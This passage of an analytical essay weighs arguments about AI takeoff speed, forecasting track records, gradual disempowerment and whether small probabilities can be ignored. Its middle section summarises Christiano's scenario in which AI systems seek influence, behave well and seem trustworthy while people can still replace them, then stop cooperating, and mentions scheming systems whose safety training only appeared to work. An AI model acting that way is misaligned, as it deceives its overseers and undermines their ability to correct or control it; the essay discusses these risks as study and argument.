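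- The background theory may be wrong. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay also heats it.
- The theory may be right but the model too narrow. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.
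- The calculation may contain a slip. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

Their main case is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which some critics feared would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. A safety analysis had concluded that there was no significant risk. Ord and colleagues asked how reliable that analysis would have to be. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, the chance of disaster would have to be below about one in 6.5 million. Even if the analysis had only a one-in-10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given such a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues argued that nobody had given a good reason to think it was that low, though they did not claim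 that it was higher.

The safety case for an earlier collider in New York State had such a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth or the stars we can see. But people could only observe an Earth that had survived, so its survival is weaker evidence than it seems. The collider had been running for five years before two researchers corrected this mistake. They still estimated the risk at below one in a trillion per year, so a flaw in a safety case doesn't always mean there is a danger.

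Some stated probabilities are too small to be anyone's real credence. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ when discussing a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. The physics may well imply such a number, but nobody can be that sure they made no mistake.

### From 30% to 7%

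The same formula works for takeoff. As an illustration, suppose that a reader starts with a 30% credence in a sudden takeoff and then meets an argument that implies 1% if it is sound. The reader is 80% sure that it is sound. If it isn't, it gives no reason to change their mind, so they return to 30%:

0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.008 + 0.06 = 0.068

The new credence is 6.8%, which is less than a quarter of the starting credence but almost seven times the figure the argument implies.

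Six of the 6.8 percentage points come from the possibility that the argument is unsound. The result therefore depends mostly on how much the reader doubts the argument and what they would believe without it. The table varies one illustrative input at a time.

| Change to the example | Credence in a sudden takeoff |
|---|---|
| No change | 6.8% |
| The argument implies 0%, not 1% | 6.0% |
| The argument implies 15% | 18% |
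| The reader is 50% sure that it is sound | 15.5% |
| The reader is 95% sure | 2.5% |
| The reader would return to 10% if it were unsound | 2.8% |
| The reader would return to 40% | 8.8% |

Making the argument's conclusion more extreme would hardly lower the probability further. Even an argument that a sudden takeoff is impossible would leave the probability at 6%, while checking the original argument carefully enough to become 95% sure of it would lower the probability to 2.5%.

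Returning to exactly 30% is a simplification. An argument can fail and still be partly right. For example, ideas in AI research may get harder to find, but not quickly enough to prevent an explosion. The reader should then end up below 30%. But if the original 30% already allowed for the possibility of a good argument against a sudden takeoff, learning that the best one fails is a reason to go above 30%.

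How far an argument should lower the probability also depends on what the argument is about. Hanson and Christiano argue mainly against jumps and runaway projects, so someone persuaded by them might still give a sudden takeoff a 15% chance if their arguments are sound, and 18% overall after allowing for the possibility that they aren't. Only an argument about how long takeoff lasts could justify a probability close to 1%.

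Nobody can measure the 80%, but one way to estimate it is to ask how often equally convincing arguments about similarly speculative questions have proved sound. The collider reports relied on well-tested physics, whereas arguments about takeoff rely on analogies and simple models, so a 20% chance of failure does not seem too high. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) is broadly sympathetic to scepticism about imminent superintelligence but considers none of the sceptical arguments decisive.

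### A check with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives another way to reach a number. The evidence here is that the reader has met such a persuasive argument. The reader estimates how much more likely this would be if the argument's conclusion, that takeoff will not be sudden, were true than if it were false.

Suppose the answer is five times. A credence of 30% means odds of 3 to 7 in favour of a sudden takeoff. Dividing the odds by five gives 3 to 35, or a probability of about 8%. This is close to the 7% from the other method.

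To justify lowering the probability to 1%, readers would have to be about 42 times more likely to see the argument if its conclusion were true than if it were false. That is hard to believe, because intelligent people have written persuasive arguments on both sides of this question for years, and where they contradict each other, at least one side is wrong. Readers also tend to see the best arguments, since poor ones attract less attention. If enough people look for reasons to doubt a sudden takeoff, someone will probably find a persuasive one whether or not the doubt is justified. A reader who thinks this reduces the factor from five to two should lower the probability only to about 18%.

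Comparing the two methods can expose overconfidence, but their agreement is not extra evidence because both depend on the same person's judgement of the same argument. Being 99% sure that the argument is sound would lower the credence to 1.3%, which corresponds to a factor of about 33. Someone who wouldn't defend a factor that large has probably overestimated how sure they are.

### Several arguments with a shared premise

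If a reader finds three arguments persuasive, each with a 20% chance of being unsound, and their flaws are independent, the chance that all three are unsound is only 0.8%. With the same illustrative numbers as before, the reader's credence in a sudden takeoff would fall to about 1.2%.

But suppose all three arguments rely on one premise, which has a 15% chance of being false and accounts for most of each argument's chance of failure. If the premise is false, all three fail. Together, the arguments then lower the credence only to about 5.4%, not much below the 6.8% that one argument gives.

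Hanson, Christiano and Thorstad all argue against a sudden takeoff by reasoning from how technology has developed while people did the research. If research works differently once AI does it, all three arguments could be wrong for the same reason. The argument from a shortage of computing power adds more evidence because it depends on a separate question, whether better researchers can make up for having too few chips.

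The arguments in the safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider worked together more effectively, because each was designed to hold even if the one before it failed. The first argument was that any black hole would quickly decay. If that was wrong, the black hole would probably keep its electric charge, and then natural collisions would already have revealed the danger. If that was wrong too, dangerous black holes would have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see. Sceptics about takeoff could do something similar by granting, for example, that ideas won't get harder to find, and then showing that experiments would still take too long.

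### Does this protect any alarming claim from refutation?

Every argument has some chance of being wrong, so it might seem that nobody could ever refute an alarming claim, since some of the original fear would always remain.

However, the formula only preserves part of the credence the reader already had. If there was no good reason for the 30%, there is no good reason for the remaining 6 points either. Ord and colleagues consider the worry that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. Nobody can completely rule this out, but there is no plausible way for it to happen, and not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous, so the starting credence gives no reason to act either way.

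People who start at 30% for a sudden takeoff therefore have to defend that number. They can point to a plausible mechanism, AI improving AI, and to signs that AI is already speeding up its own development. They can't use Tadepalli's 49%, which was not meant as a probability. Their number will be rough. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI risk with the Challenger space shuttle, whose engineers warned of danger without large statistical trials. It argues that because doing nothing is also a choice, risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities taken from expert judgement.

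The same discount applies to arguments for an intelligence explosion. For example, someone who starts at 10% and reads an argument that implies 90% should go up to 74% if they are 80% sure the argument is sound, and to 50% if they are only 50% sure. I. J. Good's argument that a machine could design ever better machines is short and persuasive, but its supporters should allow for the chance that it has a flaw.

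More evidence can also reduce the remaining doubt. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations, testing the model on smaller and more common events, and asking one team to attack the argument while another defends it. If a model with strong diminishing returns correctly predicted the next few years of AI progress, a reader might reasonably become 95% confident in that model.

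Ord and colleagues point out that their own argument could be wrong. A reader who thinks there is a 50% chance that they should just accept the persuasive argument's 1% can average 1% and 6.8%, which gives 3.9%, still nearly four times the 1%.

### The record of conceptual arguments about AI

Conceptual arguments rely on general reasoning, analogies or simple models. In a 2018 talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel questioned how much we should trust them. The classic case for an AI catastrophe used abstract concepts such as "optimization power" and toy examples such as a machine that turns the world into paperclips. Garfinkel found these somewhat persuasive but hard to connect with real AI research. In the paperclip example, a machine is already extremely capable when somebody gives it a goal, whereas machine-learning researchers shape a system's behaviour while it is becoming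 capable.

Garfinkel called the published arguments "not decisive" and complained that few sceptics had examined them in detail. If the starting credence in a sudden takeoff came mostly from such arguments, this is a reason to lower it. But Hanson's UberTool argument and Christiano's argument about a slightly worse predecessor are conceptual too, so this is also a reason to be less than 80% sure of them.

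Past predictions give some idea of which reasoning works, although they are hard to score. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* searched about 700 pages of the foom debate for predictions that later events had tested, and concluded that Hanson probably did a little better, partly because Yudkowsky had underestimated the importance of computing power. Readers disputed many of the scores. Some thought Hanson should lose points for admiring Cyc, a project to write human knowledge into a computer by hand, which is not how today's AI acquired its knowledge. The scored predictions did not test foom itself. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* criticises Yudkowsky's wider record, describing a series of dramatic and seemingly overconfident beliefs about technology.

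Forecasters who expected slower AI progress have recently done badly. In 2022 a tournament collected predictions from 169 experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records on ordinary forecasting questions). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters also gave low probabilities to the scores that AI reached on three other tests. However, the participants overestimated progress in clean hydrogen and carbon capture.

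Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern in the 18 months to October 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. But Williams reports that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. Among the groups Todd compared, it was mostly the leaders of AI companies who were too optimistic, and only slightly.

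Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes one exception, a coding test on which some forecasters expected scores of about 90% but the best AI systems reached only about 80%. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on economic output or employment by now.

Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario written in 2021, is probably the best-known success. *Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025) identified 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 completely right, 9 ambiguous or partly right and 7 wrong. The grader spent only about an hour on this and relied mostly on intuition. The result is more impressive because Kokotajlo meant the scenario as one way things might go, not as a list of firm predictions.

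Some of Kokotajlo's predictions were too cautious. His scenario had AI first beating people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that this happened in 2022. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, observes that the technical predictions mostly held up, while those about politics and culture mostly did not. For example, AI propaganda was less of a problem than Kokotajlo feared, and the internet did not split into separate ideological versions.

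Kokotajlo's next scenario, *AI 2027*, described a takeoff during 2027 and predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Even so, the scenario was closer to what happened than most forecasts from the same period.

This record is a good reason to distrust the feeling that AI can't possibly advance so quickly. It is weaker evidence about whether takeoff will be sudden, because most of the predictions were about how capable AI would be by a certain date. Someone can be right about that by extending a trend, but an intelligence explosion would break the trend. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks. AI systems now match the best human forecasters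 on ordinary questions, but Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to learn how well this success carries over to less traditional ones.

### What informed people believe

People who know these arguments well still disagree widely, partly because they are answering different questions.

| Person | Date | Claim | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hanson | 2023 | The full foom scenario: an AI finds a far faster way to improve itself, which works across a very wide range of tasks and over many orders of magnitude. It acts as an agent, its goals change radically, and its owners don't notice. | Much less than 1% |
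| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | An intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. | About 20% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | November 2026 | The same claim as Erdil's | Above 50% |

Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Kokotajlo gave their figures in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation published on 27 November (Patel, 2026). Erdil mainly doubts that AI could keep improving itself with a fixed supply of chips and data, fast enough to produce something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gives that a 10–20% chance within three years and thinks the evidence is not strong enough for a higher figure. Kokotajlo expects companies to fully automate AI research soon, with slightly better than even odds of this happening in 2027, and expects progress to accelerate a great deal afterwards.

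Hanson's figure is so low partly because his scenario has many parts. If five conditions each had a 30% chance, even given that the others were met, the chance of all five would be only 0.24%. An explosion shared among three companies, or one whose dangers the owners noticed, could count for Erdil and Kokotajlo but would not be Hanson's foom. Someone could therefore consistently agree with both Hanson and Erdil.

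None of the three figures is exactly a credence in a sudden takeoff. Erdil and Kokotajlo were discussing a deadline, so a three-month takeoff in 2035 would not count, but an eighteen-month takeoff that finished in 2028 would.

A published forecast can even be mislabeled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, about its panel of AI experts, originally presented 23% as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The figure was actually the experts' prediction of what share of the panel would later say that a "rapid" scenario was the closest match to what had happened. The institute corrected the wording after a reader pointed this out.

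Probability estimates can also change quickly. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029, meaning AI that a company would prefer to the best human research team working without AI. After METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that such AI would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. Both forecasts concern when an intelligence explosion could begin rather than how fast it would go.

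Readers who start from one of these estimates should not then lower it for the familiar objections. Erdil's 20% already reflects doubts about self-improvement, so cutting it to 5% because of diminishing returns would count much of the same argument twice. The drop from 30% to 7% is appropriate only if the person who gave the 30% estimate had not already considered the argument.

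## How much of AI risk depends on a sudden takeoff?

In 2017, Hanson argued that society's main reason to worry about AI now is the possibility of a sudden takeoff, or "foom". If he is right, someone whose credence in a sudden takeoff has fallen from 30% to 7% should also lose most of their concern about AI. But several later arguments for AI risk do not depend on a sudden takeoff. They describe ways people could lose control over years or decades, despite the ordinary checks on powerful organisations.

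### Hanson's case for worrying less

Hanson starts by noting that most firms, cities and nations are already smarter and much more powerful than most individuals, yet none has destroyed the world. He argues that the people who run an organisation have good reason to keep control of it, because if they lose control they can lose their investment and face lawsuits and retaliation. Everyone else can mostly ignore how it works inside.

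When an organisation causes harm, its victims can sue it and its owners, customers can go elsewhere, other people can shun it, and political coalitions can shut it out. Outsiders rely on these checks, and rarely approve an organisation's actions in advance or study its motives in detail. AI will give organisations new ways to arrange their internal affairs, and Hanson agrees that whoever introduces these should think about losing control. But he sees no reason for the usual checks to stop protecting everyone else.

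The exception is foom, in which one small team's AI becomes better within hours or months than the rest of the world combined at some key task, such as innovating or stealing resources. Courts, rivals and coalitions might be unable to restrain such an AI, and safety would then depend more on its initial design. Hanson stresses that machines could soon become far smarter than people, and the whole world could grow much faster, without one small project outgrowing everyone else. If a project is unlikely to outgrow everyone else in this way, work on AI risk now may have much less social value.

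Hanson recognises one other motive, wanting today's people to keep control over all future generations, human or artificial. Every generation so far has slowly lost control of the world to the next, despite wills and contracts. Hanson thinks this would be very hard to change and doubts it is worth changing. His disagreement with people who fear a gradual takeoff is therefore partly about values.

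### How the case for concern changed

Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, traces how the arguments came to depend less on a sudden takeoff. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom attributed the danger to the alignment problem, the difficulty of making AI pursue the goals its designers intend. He also assumed a discontinuous jump in capability, and concluded that an existential catastrophe was likely. Christiano and Grace later dropped the assumption of a jump but kept the alignment problem. Other writers dropped both, and worried that people would misuse AI, that it would make war between great powers more likely, or that competition would gradually erode human values. Adamczewski noted that the newer arguments were less detailed than the old one, and that the risks unrelated to alignment were rarely existential.

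Without a sudden takeoff, people could still lose control gradually. That only requires AI systems in general to be far ahead of people, whereas a decisive strategic advantage requires one system to be far ahead of the second-best system. A hundred evenly matched AI companies might stop one another from taking over the world while their systems still far surpassed people. Hanson and Christiano give reasons to expect close rivals, but such rivalry would give little protection against gradual loss of control.

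### Losing control without a jump

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two ways this could happen. One begins with the fact that machine learning is best at goals that people can measure quickly, because it can try many strategies and keep whatever scores well. For example, it is easier to measure whether an advertisement changed someone's vote than whether it helped them vote wisely.

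Companies, police forces and legislatures would use AI to pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want, such as profit, fewer complaints or a reputation for helping voters. This would work for a while, and people would fix the measures that went wrong. As the systems became more complex, fixing them would require AI too, and that AI would also pursue something measurable. Eventually police systems might reduce complaints by suppressing them and hiding failures, while companies made much of their profit by manipulating customers. People would gradually lose the ability to steer society, and there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

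Hanson's checks would be weak here because they depend on people noticing the harm. The courts and legislatures that should restrain companies would have the same problem as the companies. Competition would discourage countries from slowing down, since any that did would fall behind economically and militarily. Social norms would not help much either, since people really would be getting richer for a time, and well-informed people would disagree about whether the change was bad.

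The doubtful step is the claim that repairs must eventually fail. People have replaced bad measures before, and they would discover many problems while the systems were still weak. However, they may not fix every problem they discover. The owners of a slightly faulty system may keep using it because it is still very useful.

In Christiano's other story, some AI systems actively seek influence:

1. Developers train AI by trying many patterns of behaviour and reinforcing those that score well.
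2. A system that wanted influence for its own ends could also score well, because good performance is how it would get influence.
3. If such a system understood how people tested it, tests for trustworthiness would reward it for seeming trustworthy.
4. Companies and governments would come to depend on systems like this, which would behave well while people could still replace them.
5. A war, disaster or cyberattack would cause many automated systems to fail together. If people could no longer recover, the influence-seeking systems would have no more reason to cooperate.

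This scenario would end suddenly even if AI capabilities grew smoothly throughout. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* makes a similar point against the view that gradual progress gives people more than one attempt at making AI safe. If earlier systems were already scheming and safety training had only appeared to work, the sudden change would come with the first system able to take over.

Law and competition might still stop a single rogue system, but they would be much less effective if the systems enforcing the law or competing with it had the same hidden fault. Christiano does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. One reason for hope is that developers change AI systems gradually, so they might give a system roughly the right aims before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from deception.

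Speed still matters to Christiano. *What failure looks like* describes fast takeoff as a risk factor that makes both problems worse, but adds "I'm scared even if we have several years." With a fast enough takeoff, the same failures would happen inside one laboratory instead of across the economy. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano makes the broader point that one could remove almost every aggravating factor he lists and some risk would remain.

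### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) examines a more basic weakness in Hanson's checks. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. About 60% of US economic output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of output. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator's police can refuse an order. This need for cooperation may give people more control over a government than voting does.

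AI could remove that need in stages. Firms would replace workers with cheaper or better AI, and firms that refused would lose business to their competitors. In one simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so early prosperity would be poor evidence that people were safe. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, as is already the case in some oil-rich states that depend little on taxing their citizens. Automated surveillance and policing would also make protest easier to suppress. All of these steps could happen without any AI seeking power, and with each system doing what its owner asked.

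Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy institution won't necessarily correct a failing one, because influence can also run the other way. The tobacco industry, for example, used its wealth to shape both law and public opinion. Fixing one institution can also put more strain on another. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could keep buying things, but they would depend on a state that no longer depended on them.

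This directly challenges Hanson's analogy. Today's powerful organisations, and the organisations that restrain them, are made up of people. Strikes and boycotts work because employers need workers and sellers need customers. Law and competition might continue among AI-run organisations but do little to protect anyone who has nothing those organisations need.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that an intelligence explosion is close, and expects people to keep doing the work between well-defined tasks even if AI can do every such task. He thinks this human bottleneck is essential for staying in control, and that fully automated self-improvement could remove it. He agrees with Kulveit and colleagues that people keep control partly by remaining necessary, but they disagree about how long people will remain necessary.

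It is also unclear how bad the result would be. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be rich but have little say over the future, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. They consider even relative disempowerment an enormous loss of human potential. Hanson could see it as one more generation giving way to the next, so people who expect the same future could still disagree about whether it would be an existential catastrophe.

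### Many smaller failures

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt event, such as a superintelligence seizing the world's resources. In an accumulative one, smaller harms from many AI systems weaken society over time until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals hack household devices to steal identities and spy on people, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, disinformation fuels riots, and governments cannot coordinate because each has its own crisis. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

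People in this scenario have no single rogue organisation to sue or boycott, so some of Hanson's checks are less useful. But politics can still respond to such scattered harms. Financial regulators already look for risks that build up across many banks, and Kasirzadeh proposes similar monitoring for AI.

The argument's hardest claim to defend is that the collapse would be permanent. Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread around the world, but not that survivors could never rebuild. Accumulative risk is therefore a strong reason to expect serious harm without a sudden takeoff, but a weaker reason to expect an existential catastrophe.

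### Would people fight back?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for describing feedback that makes the danger worse while leaving out feedback that could reduce it. People react when technology threatens them. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the textile workers were.

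Jedlička also expects different countries to follow different paths. The European Union has stricter AI laws than the United States and a stronger tradition of social protection, while China's government tightly controls its companies. Kulveit and colleagues describe disempowerment as "global and permanent", so the disempowerment they describe would have to happen under all these systems.

These are good reasons to doubt that people would lose control smoothly or everywhere at once, but weaker reasons to think that resistance would succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Competition between countries could also push the more cautious ones to relax their rules. People would have to act while employers and governments still needed them, and a twenty-year takeoff would give them much longer to do so than a three-year one.

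Jedlička's "social singularity" is a sudden break in society caused by the expectation that superhuman AI is coming. Conflict over AI could therefore become severe before it arrives. Resistance to AI might prevent a gradual loss of control, but it could also create new dangers.

### How the numbers change

The total risk is the sum of the risks from the two kinds of takeoff:

Total risk = P(sudden) × P(catastrophe | sudden) + P(gradual) × P(catastrophe | gradual)

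As an illustration, suppose that the chance of an existential catastrophe is 20% if takeoff is sudden and 5% if it is gradual, and that superhuman AI does arrive in one way or the other. For someone with a 30% credence in a sudden takeoff, the total is

0.30 × 20% + 0.70 × 5% = 6% + 3.5% = 9.5%

If the credence falls to 7%, the total becomes

0.07 × 20% + 0.93 × 5% = 1.4% + 4.65% = 6.05%

The chance of a sudden takeoff has fallen by more than three quarters, but the total risk has fallen by only about a third, because most of that probability has shifted to a gradual takeoff, which is safer but still dangerous.

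At the start, sudden takeoffs contributed 6 of the 9.5 percentage points of risk. If all those takeoffs had been gradual, they would still have contributed 1.5 points, so suddenness accounted for 4.5 points, a little under half the total. Someone who became certain that takeoff would be gradual would still put the total risk at 5%.

The next table keeps the 20% risk for a sudden takeoff and varies the risk for a gradual one. All the numbers are illustrative.

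| Risk if takeoff is gradual | Total when P(sudden) is 30% | Total when P(sudden) is 7% | Fall in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0% | 1.4% | 77% |
| 1% | 6.7% | 2.3% | 65% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 6.1% | 36% |
| 10% | 13.0% | 10.7% | 18% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 20.0% | None |

Hanson's conclusion is close to the top row. If ordinary checks would almost always contain a gradual takeoff, a persuasive argument against a sudden one removes most of the estimated risk. Someone who thinks Christiano or Kulveit and colleagues are probably right is closer to the lower rows, where the same argument lowers the estimate much less. The dispute is therefore mostly about how dangerous a gradual takeoff would be. The risk given a sudden takeoff also matters. If it were 50% instead of 20%, with the gradual risk at 5%, the argument would lower the total from 18.5% to about 8%.

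The calculation also assumes that all gradual takeoffs are equally dangerous, which is unlikely. An argument against a three-month takeoff may mostly make a two-year takeoff more likely, with little effect on the chance of a thirty-year one. Suppose that the 23 percentage points that leave the sudden scenario all move to a two-year takeoff with a 10% risk of catastrophe, while the 70 points already on gradual takeoffs keep their 5% risk. The total risk then falls by about a quarter, to 7.2%.

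Some arguments about takeoff speed also affect estimates of the gradual risk. If AI research stays slow because people remain essential to it, as Narayanan expects, that is a reason to think people will keep more control too. A shortage of computing power has a less clear effect on that risk, because it would slow progress but could also concentrate AI in a few companies.

Hanson's conclusion was about the value of working on AI risk, which depends on more than the size of the risk. Garfinkel points out that an event can be enormously important without giving anyone a good way to influence it. An English person in 1780 who wanted the Industrial Revolution to go well would have had little idea what to do. Gradual disempowerment may be similarly hard to influence, since it involves whole economies and governments. Its probability is a reason to look for useful work, though there may be none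 to find.

### Speed and direction

Two commentators questioned the focus on suddenness in November 2026. Smith (2026), an economics blogger, writes in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that almost every discussion of AI safety he comes across is about whether AI will soon start improving itself explosively, and whether to slow progress to prevent this. He increasingly doubts that this is the right discussion to have.

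The illustrative numbers partly support that doubt. At a 7% credence in a sudden takeoff, more than three quarters of the remaining risk comes from gradual takeoffs, so a debate only about explosions would leave out most of the risk. At 30%, though, most of the risk comes from sudden takeoffs. The explosion debate also covers how many years people would have to respond, not just jumps and runaway projects.

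Williams divides the claims of people who expect imminent superintelligence into claims about direction and claims about speed and scale. The best sceptical arguments suggest that AI will improve itself more slowly, have more uneven abilities and change the world more gradually than these people expect. Sceptics who make these arguments do not dispute that AI is heading towards automating its own development, surpassing people and transforming society. Williams considers this agreement about direction hugely important.

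Most arguments for gradual risk depend much more on the direction of change than on its speed, but scale still matters. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on AI replacing people in almost every important role, so it would be much weaker if AI became superhuman at mathematics and programming but remained poor at other work. A sceptic who doubts only the speed of progress should keep most of the concern about gradual disempowerment, while one who doubts that AI will ever be so broadly capable can reasonably be less concerned.

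### Better reasons or excuses?

Moving from one argument to another can look suspicious. In his 2018 talk, Garfinkel warned of "justification drift", in which a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons change. He compared this to a car's check-engine light, which is a reason to look for a fault but does not prove there is one. He thought there were social reasons to be wary. AI is fun to talk about, and interest in it had become part of the community's culture. Sceptical researchers rarely wrote detailed criticisms, and nobody can quickly tell whether an attempt to improve the distant future has worked.

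New reasons can still be better than old ones. People once drained marshes to prevent malaria because they blamed bad air. After scientists found that mosquitoes carried the disease, draining marshes still made sense, but for a better reason. The discovery also led people to take new measures, such as putting up window screens, which keep out mosquitoes but not air.

Some of the apparent drift also comes from different people making different arguments. In *The Problem*, an introduction to AI risk from Yudkowsky's research institute (MIRI), Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) still expect human-level AI to lead quickly to superintelligence. They did not abandon that argument when Christiano proposed a different one. Garfinkel found that people who worried about AI had quite diverse reasons, many of them unpublished. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* suggests that the change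 looks larger when people confuse discontinuous progress with fast progress.

People can start checking whether their reasons have drifted by looking at their own risk estimates. In the main illustration, losing most of the credence in a sudden takeoff lowers the total risk from 9.5% to about 6%. Someone who still estimates 9.5% afterwards must now put the risk from a gradual takeoff at about 8.7%, up from 5%. They should be able to say what they learned that justifies the increase. Reading Christiano's argument for the first time might justify it, but if they already knew the argument when they chose 5%, counting it again is a sign of drift.

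Readers can also ask whether the new argument would persuade someone who had never worried about foom, and whether it has changed what its proponents do. Someone who now fears that governments will stop needing their citizens, but supports the same projects as before, should be able to explain how those projects help with the new problem. There may be a good explanation, since some work, such as research into whether AI systems are deceiving their operators, could help in either a sudden or a gradual takeoff.

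A sound new reason for concern should also be open to evidence against it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the shares of economic output that go to labour and to AI, and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems. If AI became very capable and spread throughout the economy, but labour's share stayed near 60% and people still made the important decisions, anyone worried about gradual disempowerment should worry less.

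## When is a probability small enough to ignore?

People drive to work and eat in restaurants without calculating their chance of dying, and someone whose credence in a sudden takeoff has fallen to 7% may want to ignore that risk in the same way.

The usual argument against ignoring a small probability is that it should be multiplied by the stakes. In the running illustration, a 7% credence in a sudden takeoff implies a 1.4% chance of catastrophe from that source. If the catastrophe killed all 8 billion or so people alive, the expected loss would be roughly 112 million lives. A measure that removed a tenth of this risk would save about 11 million lives in expectation, although it would most likely make no difference.

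Counting future generations raises the stakes much further. Bostrom argued in 2013 that at least 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. On that assumption, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million lives. Many people who accept the calculation for a 1.4% risk are uneasy about applying it to such small probabilities, because the same reasoning could justify almost any sacrifice for even a tiny chance of preventing extinction.

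### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

Bostrom illustrated the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), which takes its title from a phrase of Yudkowsky's. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a fantastic reward. Suppose Pascal thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that the mugger has magical powers and will keep his word. The mugger can then offer 1,000 trillion extra days of happy life, for an expected gain of 1,000 days, worth far more than the wallet. If Pascal thinks the chance is smaller, the mugger can offer more days to make up for it.

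One reply is that bigger promises are less believable. This protects Pascal only if the probability always falls at least as fast as the promised reward grows, which is hard to show.

Philosophers call the general problem fanaticism. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defines it as the view that any chance of a benefit, however small, is better than any given guaranteed benefit if the uncertain benefit is large enough. In the paper's example, a donor can give $2,000 to one of two charities. One would certainly save a life by preventing malaria. The other studies how to compute with positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the distant future, and has a minute chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. Maximising expected value favours the positronium research even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

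### Proposals for a cut-off

A natural solution is to treat very improbable outcomes as impossible. According to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714 to deal with the St Petersburg game, a coin-tossing game with infinite expected winnings that nobody would pay much to play.

Later writers proposed specific thresholds. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000, because that was roughly the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day, and such men do not worry about it. The mathematician Condorcet chose one in 144,768. The philosopher Bradley Monton, who revived the idea in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, set his threshold at about one in two quadrillion, though he thinks others can reasonably choose differently.

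Buffon's threshold is 200 billion times as high as Monton's, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that either is right. It also seems odd for a disaster to matter enormously when its probability is just above the threshold and not at all when it is just below.

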